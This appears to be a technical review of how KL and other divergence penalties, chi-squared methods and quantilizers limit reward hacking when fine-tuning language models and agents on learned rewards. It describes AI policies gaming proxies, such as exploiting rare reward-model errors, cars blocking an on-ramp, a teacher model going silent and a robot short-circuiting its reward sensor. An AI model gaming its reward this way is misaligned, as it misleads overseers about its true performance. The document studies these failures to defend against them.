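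An example in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) suggests how the danger of a small β depends on the number of comparisons, n. The starting model produces a rare response with probability 1/(2n). This response does not appear in the data, but the learner wrongly gives it the highest reward. If β is below 1/(2 log n), DPO makes a good, common response less likely than it was under the starting model. With 10,000 comparisons, this threshold is about 0.054, and the policy produces the rare response 1.5% of the time at β = 0.1 but 69% of the time at β = 0.05.

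The best β in these studies ranges from 0.002 to 5, but the studies also differ in model, task and label quality, so their results do not show how the best β depends on the number of comparisons. Whether a KL penalty reduces the number of human comparisons needed for the intended behavior therefore remains largely untested.

### An experiment that would test the claim

To measure the limit's effect directly, researchers could train the same starting model on nested subsets of one preference dataset, for example with 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 comparisons. Each subset should cover the same prompts, so that adding comparisons does not also add new kinds of question. For every subset, researchers would try several penalty strengths, including zero, and repeat each run with different random seeds. They would tune the learning rate and stopping point separately for each penalty strength,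 because a badly tuned run without a penalty could make the penalty look more useful than it is. The prompts used for tuning would be excluded from the final evaluation.

The main result would be the number of comparisons needed to reach a chosen level of true reward. If the best penalized policy reached it with 10,000 comparisons and the best unpenalized one needed 30,000, the penalty would have saved two-thirds of the comparisons. Reporting scores on the penalized goal separately would show whether the saving applied only to that goal. The theory predicts a larger saving for behaviors that the starting model often shows, so researchers could repeat the test with one behavior it often shows and one it rarely shows.

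The experiment would also show how β should change as the number of comparisons, n, grows. The earlier tradeoff between learning error and compromise implies that the best β shrinks like 1/√n, so it should fall tenfold between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons. In the majority-vote example, the best β shrinks like 1/n, so it falls a hundredfold over the same range. The danger threshold in the DPO example falls by a factor of only about 1.7.

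Researchers could separate the effect of the limit from that of fresh feedback by testing each penalty with comparisons collected at the start and with comparisons collected during training. They could also compare a fixed anchor with a moving one under both schedules. A gold reward model could label the comparisons in all these runs, and people could then label and judge a smaller set to check whether the result holds for human preferences.

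## When does staying close in KL fail to protect?

By the distribution-shift argument, the reward model can overestimate the improvement of a policy within K nats of the reference policy π0 by at most s√(2K), where s is the typical size of the reward model's errors on π0's responses. This assumes that enormous errors are extremely rare. A good outcome also requires that s shrinks as people label more comparisons, and that π0 behaves acceptably. If any of these assumptions fails, a policy can stay close to π0 in KL divergence and still behave badly, and more comparisons may not help.

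### Rare but enormous errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(t · (e − m)) in the derivation of s√(2K) is infinite for every positive t, so the derivation gives no finite bound.

The gap in the proof reflects a real problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π0, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

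They pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t. Since each of these responses scores more than t, together they add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence from π0 is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the probability that π0 gives a response above the threshold. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold brings the KL divergence towards zero without reducing the gain.

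For example, suppose the reward model's error on π0's responses exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The errors have a standard deviation of only 0.87. Now suppose a policy raises the probability of errors above a given t to 10/t and keeps all other responses in their original proportions.

| Threshold t | Probability under π0 | Probability under the new policy | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence |
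|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 | 1 million |

In the last row, s√(2K) would limit the rise to 0.17, but the actual rise is almost 90 times larger. If the errors are unrelated to the true reward, the true reward does not improve at all. The policy behaves like π0 in 999 responses out of 1,000, and the whole apparent improvement comes from the remaining one, which the reward model overrates by about 15,000. The average error can also rise without limit while the KL stays small. For example, with a threshold t of 1 million and a probability of 100/t, it rises by 150 at a KL of 0.003 nats.

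No penalty strength β fixes this, because the rescaling factor Z in the formula for the best penalized policy is infinite for every β. However, training might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, and the true reward could then rise too. They are more pessimistic about a KL budget, or a β that developers keep adjusting to hit a target KL divergence. A policy that exploits errors more severely can keep the same KL divergence by exploiting them less often or by giving up some quality elsewhere. When the proxy reward is already large, giving up quality has less effect on it, so they expect the true reward to end up close to π0's.

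### Do real reward models have such errors?

A model with a maximum response length has a finite number of possible responses, so its proxy reward has a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether the reward looks heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores were roughly normally distributed. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. On 16,000 chatbot responses, which are closer to what a real π0 produces, Starling's scores were roughly normal.

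Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling rated unusually highly. The best ones scored only modestly higher than ordinary responses and were extremely improbable. A policy that produced the top sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These tests give no sign of the catastrophic case, but they measure the proxy reward, not its error, and the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences.

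Light tails limit the exaggeration but do not guarantee an improvement. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. But Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. For example, suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Selecting for extremely high scores then finds overrated mediocre responses, however light the tails are.

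One remedy is to cap the proxy reward. This works if very high scores are mostly mistakes, but it can do harm if extreme outcomes matter. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

Another option is to limit Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. Its order-2 version equals log(1 + χ²), and in the table above χ² rises as KL divergence falls. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that limiting Rényi divergence caps the proxy gain for tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), including the heavy ones with θ below 1. The cap does not shrink to zero as the policy approaches π0, so the theorem rules out unlimited gains but does not guarantee small ones.

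Best-of-n sampling is also fairly safe, because it cannot make any response more than n times as likely. In the example above, best-of-16 has a conventional KL divergence of 1.84 nats but raises the average error by only about 1.9.

Zhang and colleagues had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially in their experiments, because common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also tested attacks that insert tokens the reward model overrates. In both settings, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

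### Knowing only the average squared error

A developer who tests a reward model on held-out data can estimate its average squared error, s², on π0's responses, but not how the error is distributed. Suppose the reward model is perfect except on a one-in-a-million response, which it overrates by 1,000s. Its average squared error is still s². A policy that gives this response 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only 1.06 nats from π0, but its average error is 100s. Under the light-tailed bound, the average error would be at most about 1.5s.

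The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that needs only s². It states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Since averaging over π is the same as averaging over π0 with weights π/π0,

average of e under π = average of (π/π0) · e under π0 ≤ √(average of (π/π0)² under π0) · s

The χ² divergence, the average of (π/π0 − 1)² under π0, equals the average of (π/π0)² minus 1, because π/π0 averages 1. Therefore

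average of e under π ≤ s · √(1 + χ²)

In the example, 1 + χ² is about 10,000, so the bound is 100s, which is exactly the error that occurs.

Now consider a policy that samples at random from the best tenth of π0's responses. It makes those responses ten times as likely and never gives the others, so 1 + χ² is 10 and the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. With the illustrative s² ≈ d/n, keeping the error below ε takes

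- n ≈ 2dK/ε² comparisons if the errors are light-tailed
- n ≈ d · (1 + χ²)/ε² comparisons if only their average square is known

With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these come to about 46,000 and 100,000. The gap widens quickly as the policy becomes more selective:

| Policy samples from | KL divergence (nats) | Comparisons, light-tailed errors | Comparisons, known average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.7 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
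| Best tenth | 2.3 | 46,000 | 100,000 |
| Best hundredth | 4.6 | 92,000 | 1 million |
| Best thousandth | 6.9 | 138,000 | 10 million |

Limiting movement saves more labels when less is known about the reward model's errors. Settling for the best tenth of responses instead of the best thousandth cuts the comparisons needed by a factor of 3 in the light-tailed case and by a factor of 100 in the worst case (last column), where the errors fall exactly on the responses that the policy selects.

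### Penalizing χ² divergence

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* turns this bound into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. In place of DPO's β · log(π/π0), χPO represents a response's reward, up to a constant, as

β · [π/π0 + log(π/π0)]

If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, the expression in brackets is about 1,007, whereas DPO's logarithm is 6.9. A policy trained with χPO can therefore fit a large reward gap with a much smaller change in probabilities. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under DPO's penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely. Under χPO's penalty, the limit is about 11 times, ignoring constants.

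The new expression corresponds to penalizing the sum of KL divergence and half the χ² divergence. The χ² part protects against errors on rare responses. The KL part keeps every probability above zero. With a χ² penalty alone, some probabilities can be exactly zero, and the formula no longer recovers the reward for those responses.

χPO's guarantee concerns the true reward, not the penalized goal. To come within ε of a chosen policy's true reward, it needs a number of comparisons of order

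C · log N/ε²

where N is the number of candidate policies and C is 1 + χ² for the chosen policy. This leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Developers also have to tune β to C, and if they don't know C, the guarantee contains C² instead. The rate is slow, but the data only have to cover the chosen policy, not every candidate as with DPO.

In the earlier example of a rare response missing from the data, DPO's error shrinks like 1/log n even with the best β, where n is the number of comparisons, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons halves DPO's error and divides χPO's by ten.

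A small experiment on Reddit summaries found a similar pattern, though it didn't vary the number of comparisons. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO still won 51.6%, but DPO won only 0.5%. χPO hardly improved on DPO's best result but was much less sensitive to the choice of β and the number of passes.

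This protection has a large drawback when the intended behavior is rare. If π0 gives a response once in a million times, always giving that response has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from π0, but C is a million. For a developer who knew that the errors were light-tailed, the protection would still have this drawback but would guard only against errors that don't occur.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

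In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study any proxy, whether or not it comes from comparisons, whose correlation r with the true reward is positive on the situations and actions that a starting policy produces. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars try to reduce commute times, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speed is correlated with shorter commutes when the cars behave like human drivers. But cars trained on speed alone learn to block an on-ramp, which lets highway traffic flow freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

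They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the starting policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under that policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Suppose the proxy is normally distributed and r is 0.9. A policy that samples from the best half of responses by proxy reward improves the true reward by at least 0.40 standard deviations. For the best tenth, the guaranteed improvement is 0.50. For the best hundredth, the lower limit is negative, so the policy could be worse than the starting one. If r is 0.8, the guaranteed improvement for the best half falls to 0.25, and there is none for the best tenth.

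The bound also roughly estimates how many labels are needed to be sure of any improvement. If the proxy is the best estimate of the true reward given the labels, 1 − r² is its average squared error. With s² ≈ d/n and d = 100, the best tenth requires about 290 labels and the best hundredth about 1,400. These numbers are far smaller than those in the earlier table because the policy only has to beat π0, not come within 0.1 of a target.

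Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case over all true rewards whose correlation with the proxy is r. In the example, their bound raises the guarantee for the best tenth from 0.50 to 0.52. A bigger problem is that nobody knows r. They tried several values, kept the one with the best worst-case result, and acknowledged that there is no principled way to choose it.

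For tasks with many steps, protection also depends on what the developer compares when measuring distance. A KL penalty usually compares how likely the fine-tuned and starting policies are to take each action in a given situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close by this measure, but the patient's glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. On the diabetes task, the starting policy scored −72.6, and the policy trained with the usual KL penalty scored −73.4. Policies trained with their penalty scored −48.9 using KL divergence and −47.6 using χ² divergence, so changing what they compared helped far more than changing the divergence.

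For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same. In that setting, the gold reward was 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference in reward between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

Their method has to estimate the ratio of the two policies' frequencies with a separate network. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too little, so the policy still reached situations that the starting policy never visited. Training the network longer made those visits much rarer in some tasks.

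A different kind of constraint may work better than limiting any of these distances. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which discourages large gradients. On general instructions, this usually gave higher win rates than a KL penalty. With the most accurate reward model, though, regularly resetting the reference policy did slightly better.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

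All the label counts above assume that the reward model's error shrinks as people label more comparisons. Some errors don't shrink, either because people's judgments are consistently biased or because the reward model cannot represent what they want.

Suppose the people comparing answers about the sky are in a hurry and like the vague answer because it is short. They choose as if its reward were 3 instead of 0. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns a reward of 3 for the vague answer, 1 for the rambling one and 2 for the clear one. The table shows the resulting average true reward.

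| Training | Accurate labels | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 2 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.05 |
| No penalty | 2.00 | 0 |

When the labels are biased, a stronger penalty reduces the damage, but every trained policy is still worse than the reference policy. More labels of the same kind cannot help, because the reward model already predicts the labelers' choices perfectly. The fast-rate theorems still apply, but to the reward implied by the biased choices, so a learner would need few comparisons to come close to the wrong target.

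In Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, the ratings are accurate on average, but the learner's class of reward functions does not include the true one. A linear reward model, for example, cannot represent a preference for humor in casual conversation but not in medical advice unless it has a feature for that combination. The best function in the class is wrong by at most ζ on any response. After T rounds, the total shortfall on the penalized goal is at most of order

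(1/β) · [D · log(N·T) + T · ζ²]

where N is the number of reward functions in the class and D is the eluder dimension, the measure of how long new responses can keep surprising the learner. The first term grows only logarithmically, so its share per round shrinks towards zero. The second leaves a shortfall of up to about ζ²/β in every round, however many labels the learner collects. With ζ = 0.1, that is 0.02 at β = 0.5 and 0.1 at β = 0.1.

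The learner also has to know ζ or try several guesses. The theorem covers ratings with light-tailed noise, and Hong and colleagues leave comparisons and heavy-tailed noise to future work.

A stronger penalty reduces this lasting shortfall but increases the reward lost by compromising with π0, which is up to βC when the intended policy is C nats from π0. The sum, βC + ζ²/β, is never below 2ζ√C, which is 0.30 when ζ = 0.1 and C = 2.3. But if the reward model is never wrong by more than 0.1, a policy that maximizes it without a penalty loses at most 0.2 of true reward. A penalty therefore adds little protection against errors that are small everywhere. It is more useful when errors are small on π0's responses and large elsewhere.

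A KL limit can also cap the total damage without any labels. Applying the entropy inequality to the negative of the true reward shows that any policy within K nats of π0 has an average true reward at most σ√(2K) below π0's, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under π0. This holds however wrong the reward model is. The loss is at most one standard deviation when K is 0.5 and two when K is 2.

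This cap requires the true reward to have a light tail on the bad side, and in Aouad and colleagues' experiments the bad side had the longer tail. An average can also hide rare disasters. The policy that moved 1.06 nats raised the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 10%. A quantilizer-style limit, under which training could make no response more than ten times as likely, would keep that probability at or below one in 100,000.

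### When the reference policy is a learned imitation

Even a strict limit only keeps the policy close to π0, which is usually a model trained to imitate people and may sometimes do things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can be close to π0 in KL divergence, and π0 close to the people it imitates, without the policy being close to those people.

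Suppose people never insult customers, but a model trained on their conversations insults customers 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the people's behavior from the model is 0.01 nats, so the model is a good imitation by the usual standard. A fine-tuned policy that insults customers 10% of the time is 0.14 nats from the model, but its divergence from the people's behavior is infinite.

A careful predictor has reason to assign some probability to behavior it has never seen, because in a new situation it has no evidence about what people would do. Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data and favors those with shorter programs. For each explanation of how people behave, there is another that makes identical predictions until some new event occurs and then switches to predicting actions that pursue the reward. Both fit the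 past data equally well, and the second program is only slightly longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the predictor gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. A policy that is certain to make the switch then has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 14 nats over its entire lifetime.

More demonstrations hardly help, because they rule out the switch only for events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring. The safe KL budget therefore grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

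They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. A policy played a teacher talking to a simulated student and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral served as both the student and the reference policy, and the teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually gave an empty reply, which earned a neutral score of 0.5, and many such exchanges fit into one conversation.

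Most of the teacher's KL divergence from Mixtral came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing added very little divergence. Under the same total KL limit, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of empty responses as shorter ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

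A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers behaves as the trained policy did, so it was probably further from people than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations above those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time. The experiment had only seven runs, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little, and an unhelpful teacher is far from a catastrophe. But it shows that a policy can stay within a small KL budget of a learned reference and still behave in ways that people rarely would.

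One proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

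If the set includes the correct explanation, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people do. Any policy within K nats of the imitator is then also within K nats of the people. Requests for help require additional human feedback, though they become rare over time. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but they hesitate to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

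## How do proposals for systems that optimize less hard use the same trade?

Mild optimization is a family of proposals for AI systems designed to stop short of maximizing their objective. The best-known example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015. A quantilizer stays close to a distribution of behavior that people trust, much as a KL-penalized policy stays close to π0. But Taylor proposed it to limit harms that nobody had described to the system, not to learn a reward from fewer labels.

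### Sampling from the best tenth

A quantilizer uses a trusted distribution over actions, such as a model of what a person would do, a proxy reward, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and samples from the best fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer of the proxy reward over all the actions the trusted distribution could produce. For a language model, the trusted distribution is π0 and the actions are responses.

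Discarding the lower-ranked responses multiplies the probability of the others by 1/q, so no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average harm under π0

If 1% of π0's responses are harmful and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's harm rate is at most 10%. It reaches 10% only if every harmful response ranks in the top tenth by proxy reward. If harm is unrelated to the proxy reward, the rate stays at 1%. The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of.

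Any policy that makes some response more than 1/q times as likely as it is under π0 loses this guarantee, because that response might be the only harmful one. The quantilizer gets the highest proxy reward of the policies that keep the guarantee. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, says quantilizing is the best choice for someone who knows nothing about the harm except that its average under π0 is low.

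The cap also limits KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio, because no log-ratio can exceed log(1/q). For q = 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 2.3 nats. But a limit on KL divergence does not imply such a cap. The table compares four policies when the proxy reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the harmful responses are those with the highest proxy reward.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Harm rate if π0's is 1% | Harm rate if π0's is one in a million |
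|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.001% |
| KL-penalized, β = 0.47 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 43% | 0.46% |

At the same KL divergence, the KL-penalized policy gets more proxy reward than the quantilizer, but it makes the one-in-a-million harm about 4,600 times as likely, while the quantilizer makes it ten times as likely. Best-of-10 sampling also caps the increase at tenfold, and it gets slightly less proxy reward than the quantilizer.

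*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of policies that includes both the quantilizer and the KL-penalized policy. Each policy maximizes a score minus a penalty on its Rényi divergence from a base policy. At order 1, the penalty is KL divergence. At infinite order, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio of the policy's probabilities to the base policy's, and the best policy is a quantilizer. Intermediate orders give policies between these two.

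Commenters on *Explained Simply* suggest building a quantilizer from a language model by sampling from a trusted model, estimating the score that marks the top fraction q, and rejecting samples below it. Each accepted response takes about 1/q samples, so a small q requires a lot of computation. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer without all that sampling is harder, and a researcher who works on a related proposal for risk-averse AI called it an open problem in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

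### A bound on harm still needs some feedback

Unlike the bounds for penalized fine-tuning, the quantilizer's bound on harm doesn't depend on the number of labels, because it holds even if nobody learns what the harm is. It also doesn't guarantee that the responses are good, since the proxy reward could be useless.

However, the bound is only informative if people know that π0's average harm is low, and finding that out can take a lot of feedback. If they check m of π0's responses and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 3/m. Keeping a quantilizer's harm rate below 1% with q = 0.1 requires π0's rate to be below 0.1%, so people have to check about 3,000 responses. With q = 0.001, they have to check about 300,000. Milder optimization therefore saves feedback here too, though people can only detect harms they recognize.

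### Choosing q from the amount of data

In a 2023 post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, Jeremy Gillen combined the two aims by letting q depend on how well the system has learned people's values. The method starts from a generalization bound, an upper limit on the system's average error about the value of ordinary behavior. Developers can get this limit by testing the system on data held out of training. If a policy makes no behavior more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, the average error can grow by a factor of at most 1/q, by the same argument as for harm. The system then chooses the policy with the highest true value in the worst case the limit allows. More data lowers the limit, which lets the system optimize harder.

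Suppose the limit, k, applies to the average absolute gap between the proxy and the true reward. Taylor had already shown that the best policy is then always a quantilizer. Its true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. The table gives the best q when the proxy reward under π0 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Average error k | Best q | Guaranteed average true reward |
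|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 4.8% | 1.66 |
| 0.002 | 0.6% | 2.50 |

If errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, each row takes about 100 times as many labels as the one above. With k = 0.02, a developer who optimized harder by setting q to 1% would lower the guarantee from 1.66 to 0.67, and one who set q to 0.1% would have no useful guarantee.

Gillen instead measures error by how much probability the system gives to a policy's true value. With this measure, the best policy sometimes also leaves out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are least certain.

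A loose generalization bound makes the system more cautious than it needs to be. Gillen cites a bound that caps an image classifier's error at about 16%, although its actual error is about 1.8%. If q has to grow in proportion to the bound, a bound this loose would make the system sample from a pool about nine times larger than necessary. Gillen's own examples are small simulations with an invented bound, so they illustrate the method but don't test it on a trained model.

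A developer who knows the reward model's average squared error can do better than one who knows only k. Sampling from the best fraction q of responses gives 1 + χ² = 1/q, so the number of comparisons from the χ² bound, n ≈ d · (1 + χ²)/ε², becomes

n ≈ d/(qε²)

Solving for q gives q ≈ d/(nε²). This is a rough calculation, not a published theorem, and it leaves out the same corrections as the earlier formulas.

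With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the 64,832 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues would allow a q as low as about 0.15. Ten times as many would allow 0.015. If the developer knew only that the average absolute error was at most √(d/n), or 0.04, the same 64,832 comparisons would allow a q no lower than 0.39. The quantilizer's KL divergence is log(nε²/d), which has the same form as the budget rule K ≈ log(pM), with ε²/d in place of p.

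Like a KL limit, milder optimization needs less human feedback partly because it achieves a lower proxy reward. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the average proxy reward from 2.67 standard deviations to 1.75.

### Quantilizing a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is badly wrong in a few states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

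Their quantilizer explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that at most a fraction c of states are corrupt. They prove that with a threshold of 1 − √c, the average true reward is at least

(1 − √c)²

With c = 0.1%, the threshold is 0.97 and the guarantee is 0.94. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes reward can end up with almost no reward, even if it is designed to account for the fact that some readings may be corrupt.

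The guarantee holds only if there are enough good states. For any threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states must have a true reward of δ or more. At the threshold of 0.97, at least 3.2% of states qualify and at most 0.1% are corrupt, so a random pick is corrupt at most about 3% of the time. The agent must also be able to reach every state and stay there, which is rarely possible outside toy problems. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general version, but it needs far too much data and computation to be practical.

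They tested the simple idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9 each. All other tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that maximizes observed reward, and its softmax version chooses actions at random but favors those with higher estimated value.

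| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, three thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

With four good tiles and one corrupt one, choosing evenly among the tiles would earn 0.72, close to the actual results. With one good tile, it would earn 0.45, and the quantilizer earned less than that at every threshold. Individual runs also varied widely around the averages, because a quantilizer that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost nothing for the rest of the run.

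Softmax did poorly even though it also randomizes. Everitt and colleagues explain why with an example in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. With 100 actions, softmax reaches the corrupt state at least 99% of the time, whereas their quantilizer picks between the two states, not the 100 actions, and chooses each state half the time. A quantilizer that sampled from a uniform distribution over the 100 actions would do no better than softmax. Randomizing helps only if bad choices are rare in the distribution the system samples from.

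More feedback can remove the need to optimize less hard. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn the true reward if people evaluate distant states from a place where the signal is reliable. For example, someone in the kitchen could tell a robot that standing in the shower is worthless. Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilizing when this cross-checking is impossible.

### Quantilizing human demonstrations

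Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Carey splits performance into an explicit reward, which the system knows, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. The demonstrations are adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k.

If the implicit reward can only be zero or negative, a quantilizer's performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q, and no other policy has a better guarantee. This guarantee no longer holds if the implicit reward can also be very large and positive. For example, if people occasionally do something extremely valuable that the explicit reward does not count, a quantilizer may rank it low and never do it. When the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation is safe. When losses are limited but gains are not,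 either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three games, each with a proxy reward that a system could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a goal quickly, and the proxy reward is how far right it is.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, and the proxy is how far it leans forward.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely.

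People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded games respectively. Each quantilizer was a network trained to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy rewards.

Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three games and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with a larger q were hardly better than imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory's guarantee for quantilizers applies only to Video Pinball, one of these two games, because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward.

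This way of building a quantilizer requires many demonstrations. With q = 0.01, the Hopper network learned from only about 38 of the 3,835 recordings. The theorems assume exact sampling from the quantilized distribution, but a network trained on so few examples may only approximate it. Reducing q tenfold while keeping the same number of training examples requires ten times as many demonstrations.

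In a post from the same year, *When to use quantilization*, Carey lists four conditions for applying the method. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough for the task. The explicit reward and the demonstrations must together cover everything important. The system must not suppress rare but hugely beneficial actions. The explicit reward must also vary enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile. Carey was unsure whether any important real task meets all four conditions.

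### When the trusted distribution is not safe enough

The bound multiplies π0's harm, so it is weak if π0 is already harmful. If π0 causes harm 5% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could cause harm every time. One commenter on *Explained Simply* notes that language models learn partly from fiction, which can skew what they learn about how people act. Cohen and colleagues raise a similar concern in their work on learned imitations.

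Ordinary actions may also have large hidden effects that balance out. Suppose half of π0's actions eventually do 100 units of good and the other half do 100 units of harm, so the average is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could keep all the harmful actions and drop all the good ones. Its average harm would double from 50 to 100, as the bound allows, but no good would remain to offset it. According to MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Taylor's work, quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

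Another commenter on *Explained Simply* worries that a clever system could generate thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous action, so that most of the top-ranked options would be dangerous. The reply is that the options must come from the trusted distribution, not from the system that ranks them. This protection works only if developers keep the two separate.

### Many decisions in a row

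The factor of 1/q applies to each random choice, so it can compound. Suppose π0 makes an aggressive trade one time in ten, and it takes ten aggressive trades in a row to crash a market. If π0 chooses each trade independently, the probability of a crash is one in 10 billion. But if aggressive trades have the highest proxy reward, a quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 to each trade separately makes only aggressive trades, and the market crashes.

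Compounding is not a problem when each trade does separate damage, because the harms add up. The total over ten trades is then at most ten times the total under π0, the same factor as for a single trade. The bound fails only when the harm comes from a combination of decisions, but developers who don't know what the harm is can't rule that out.

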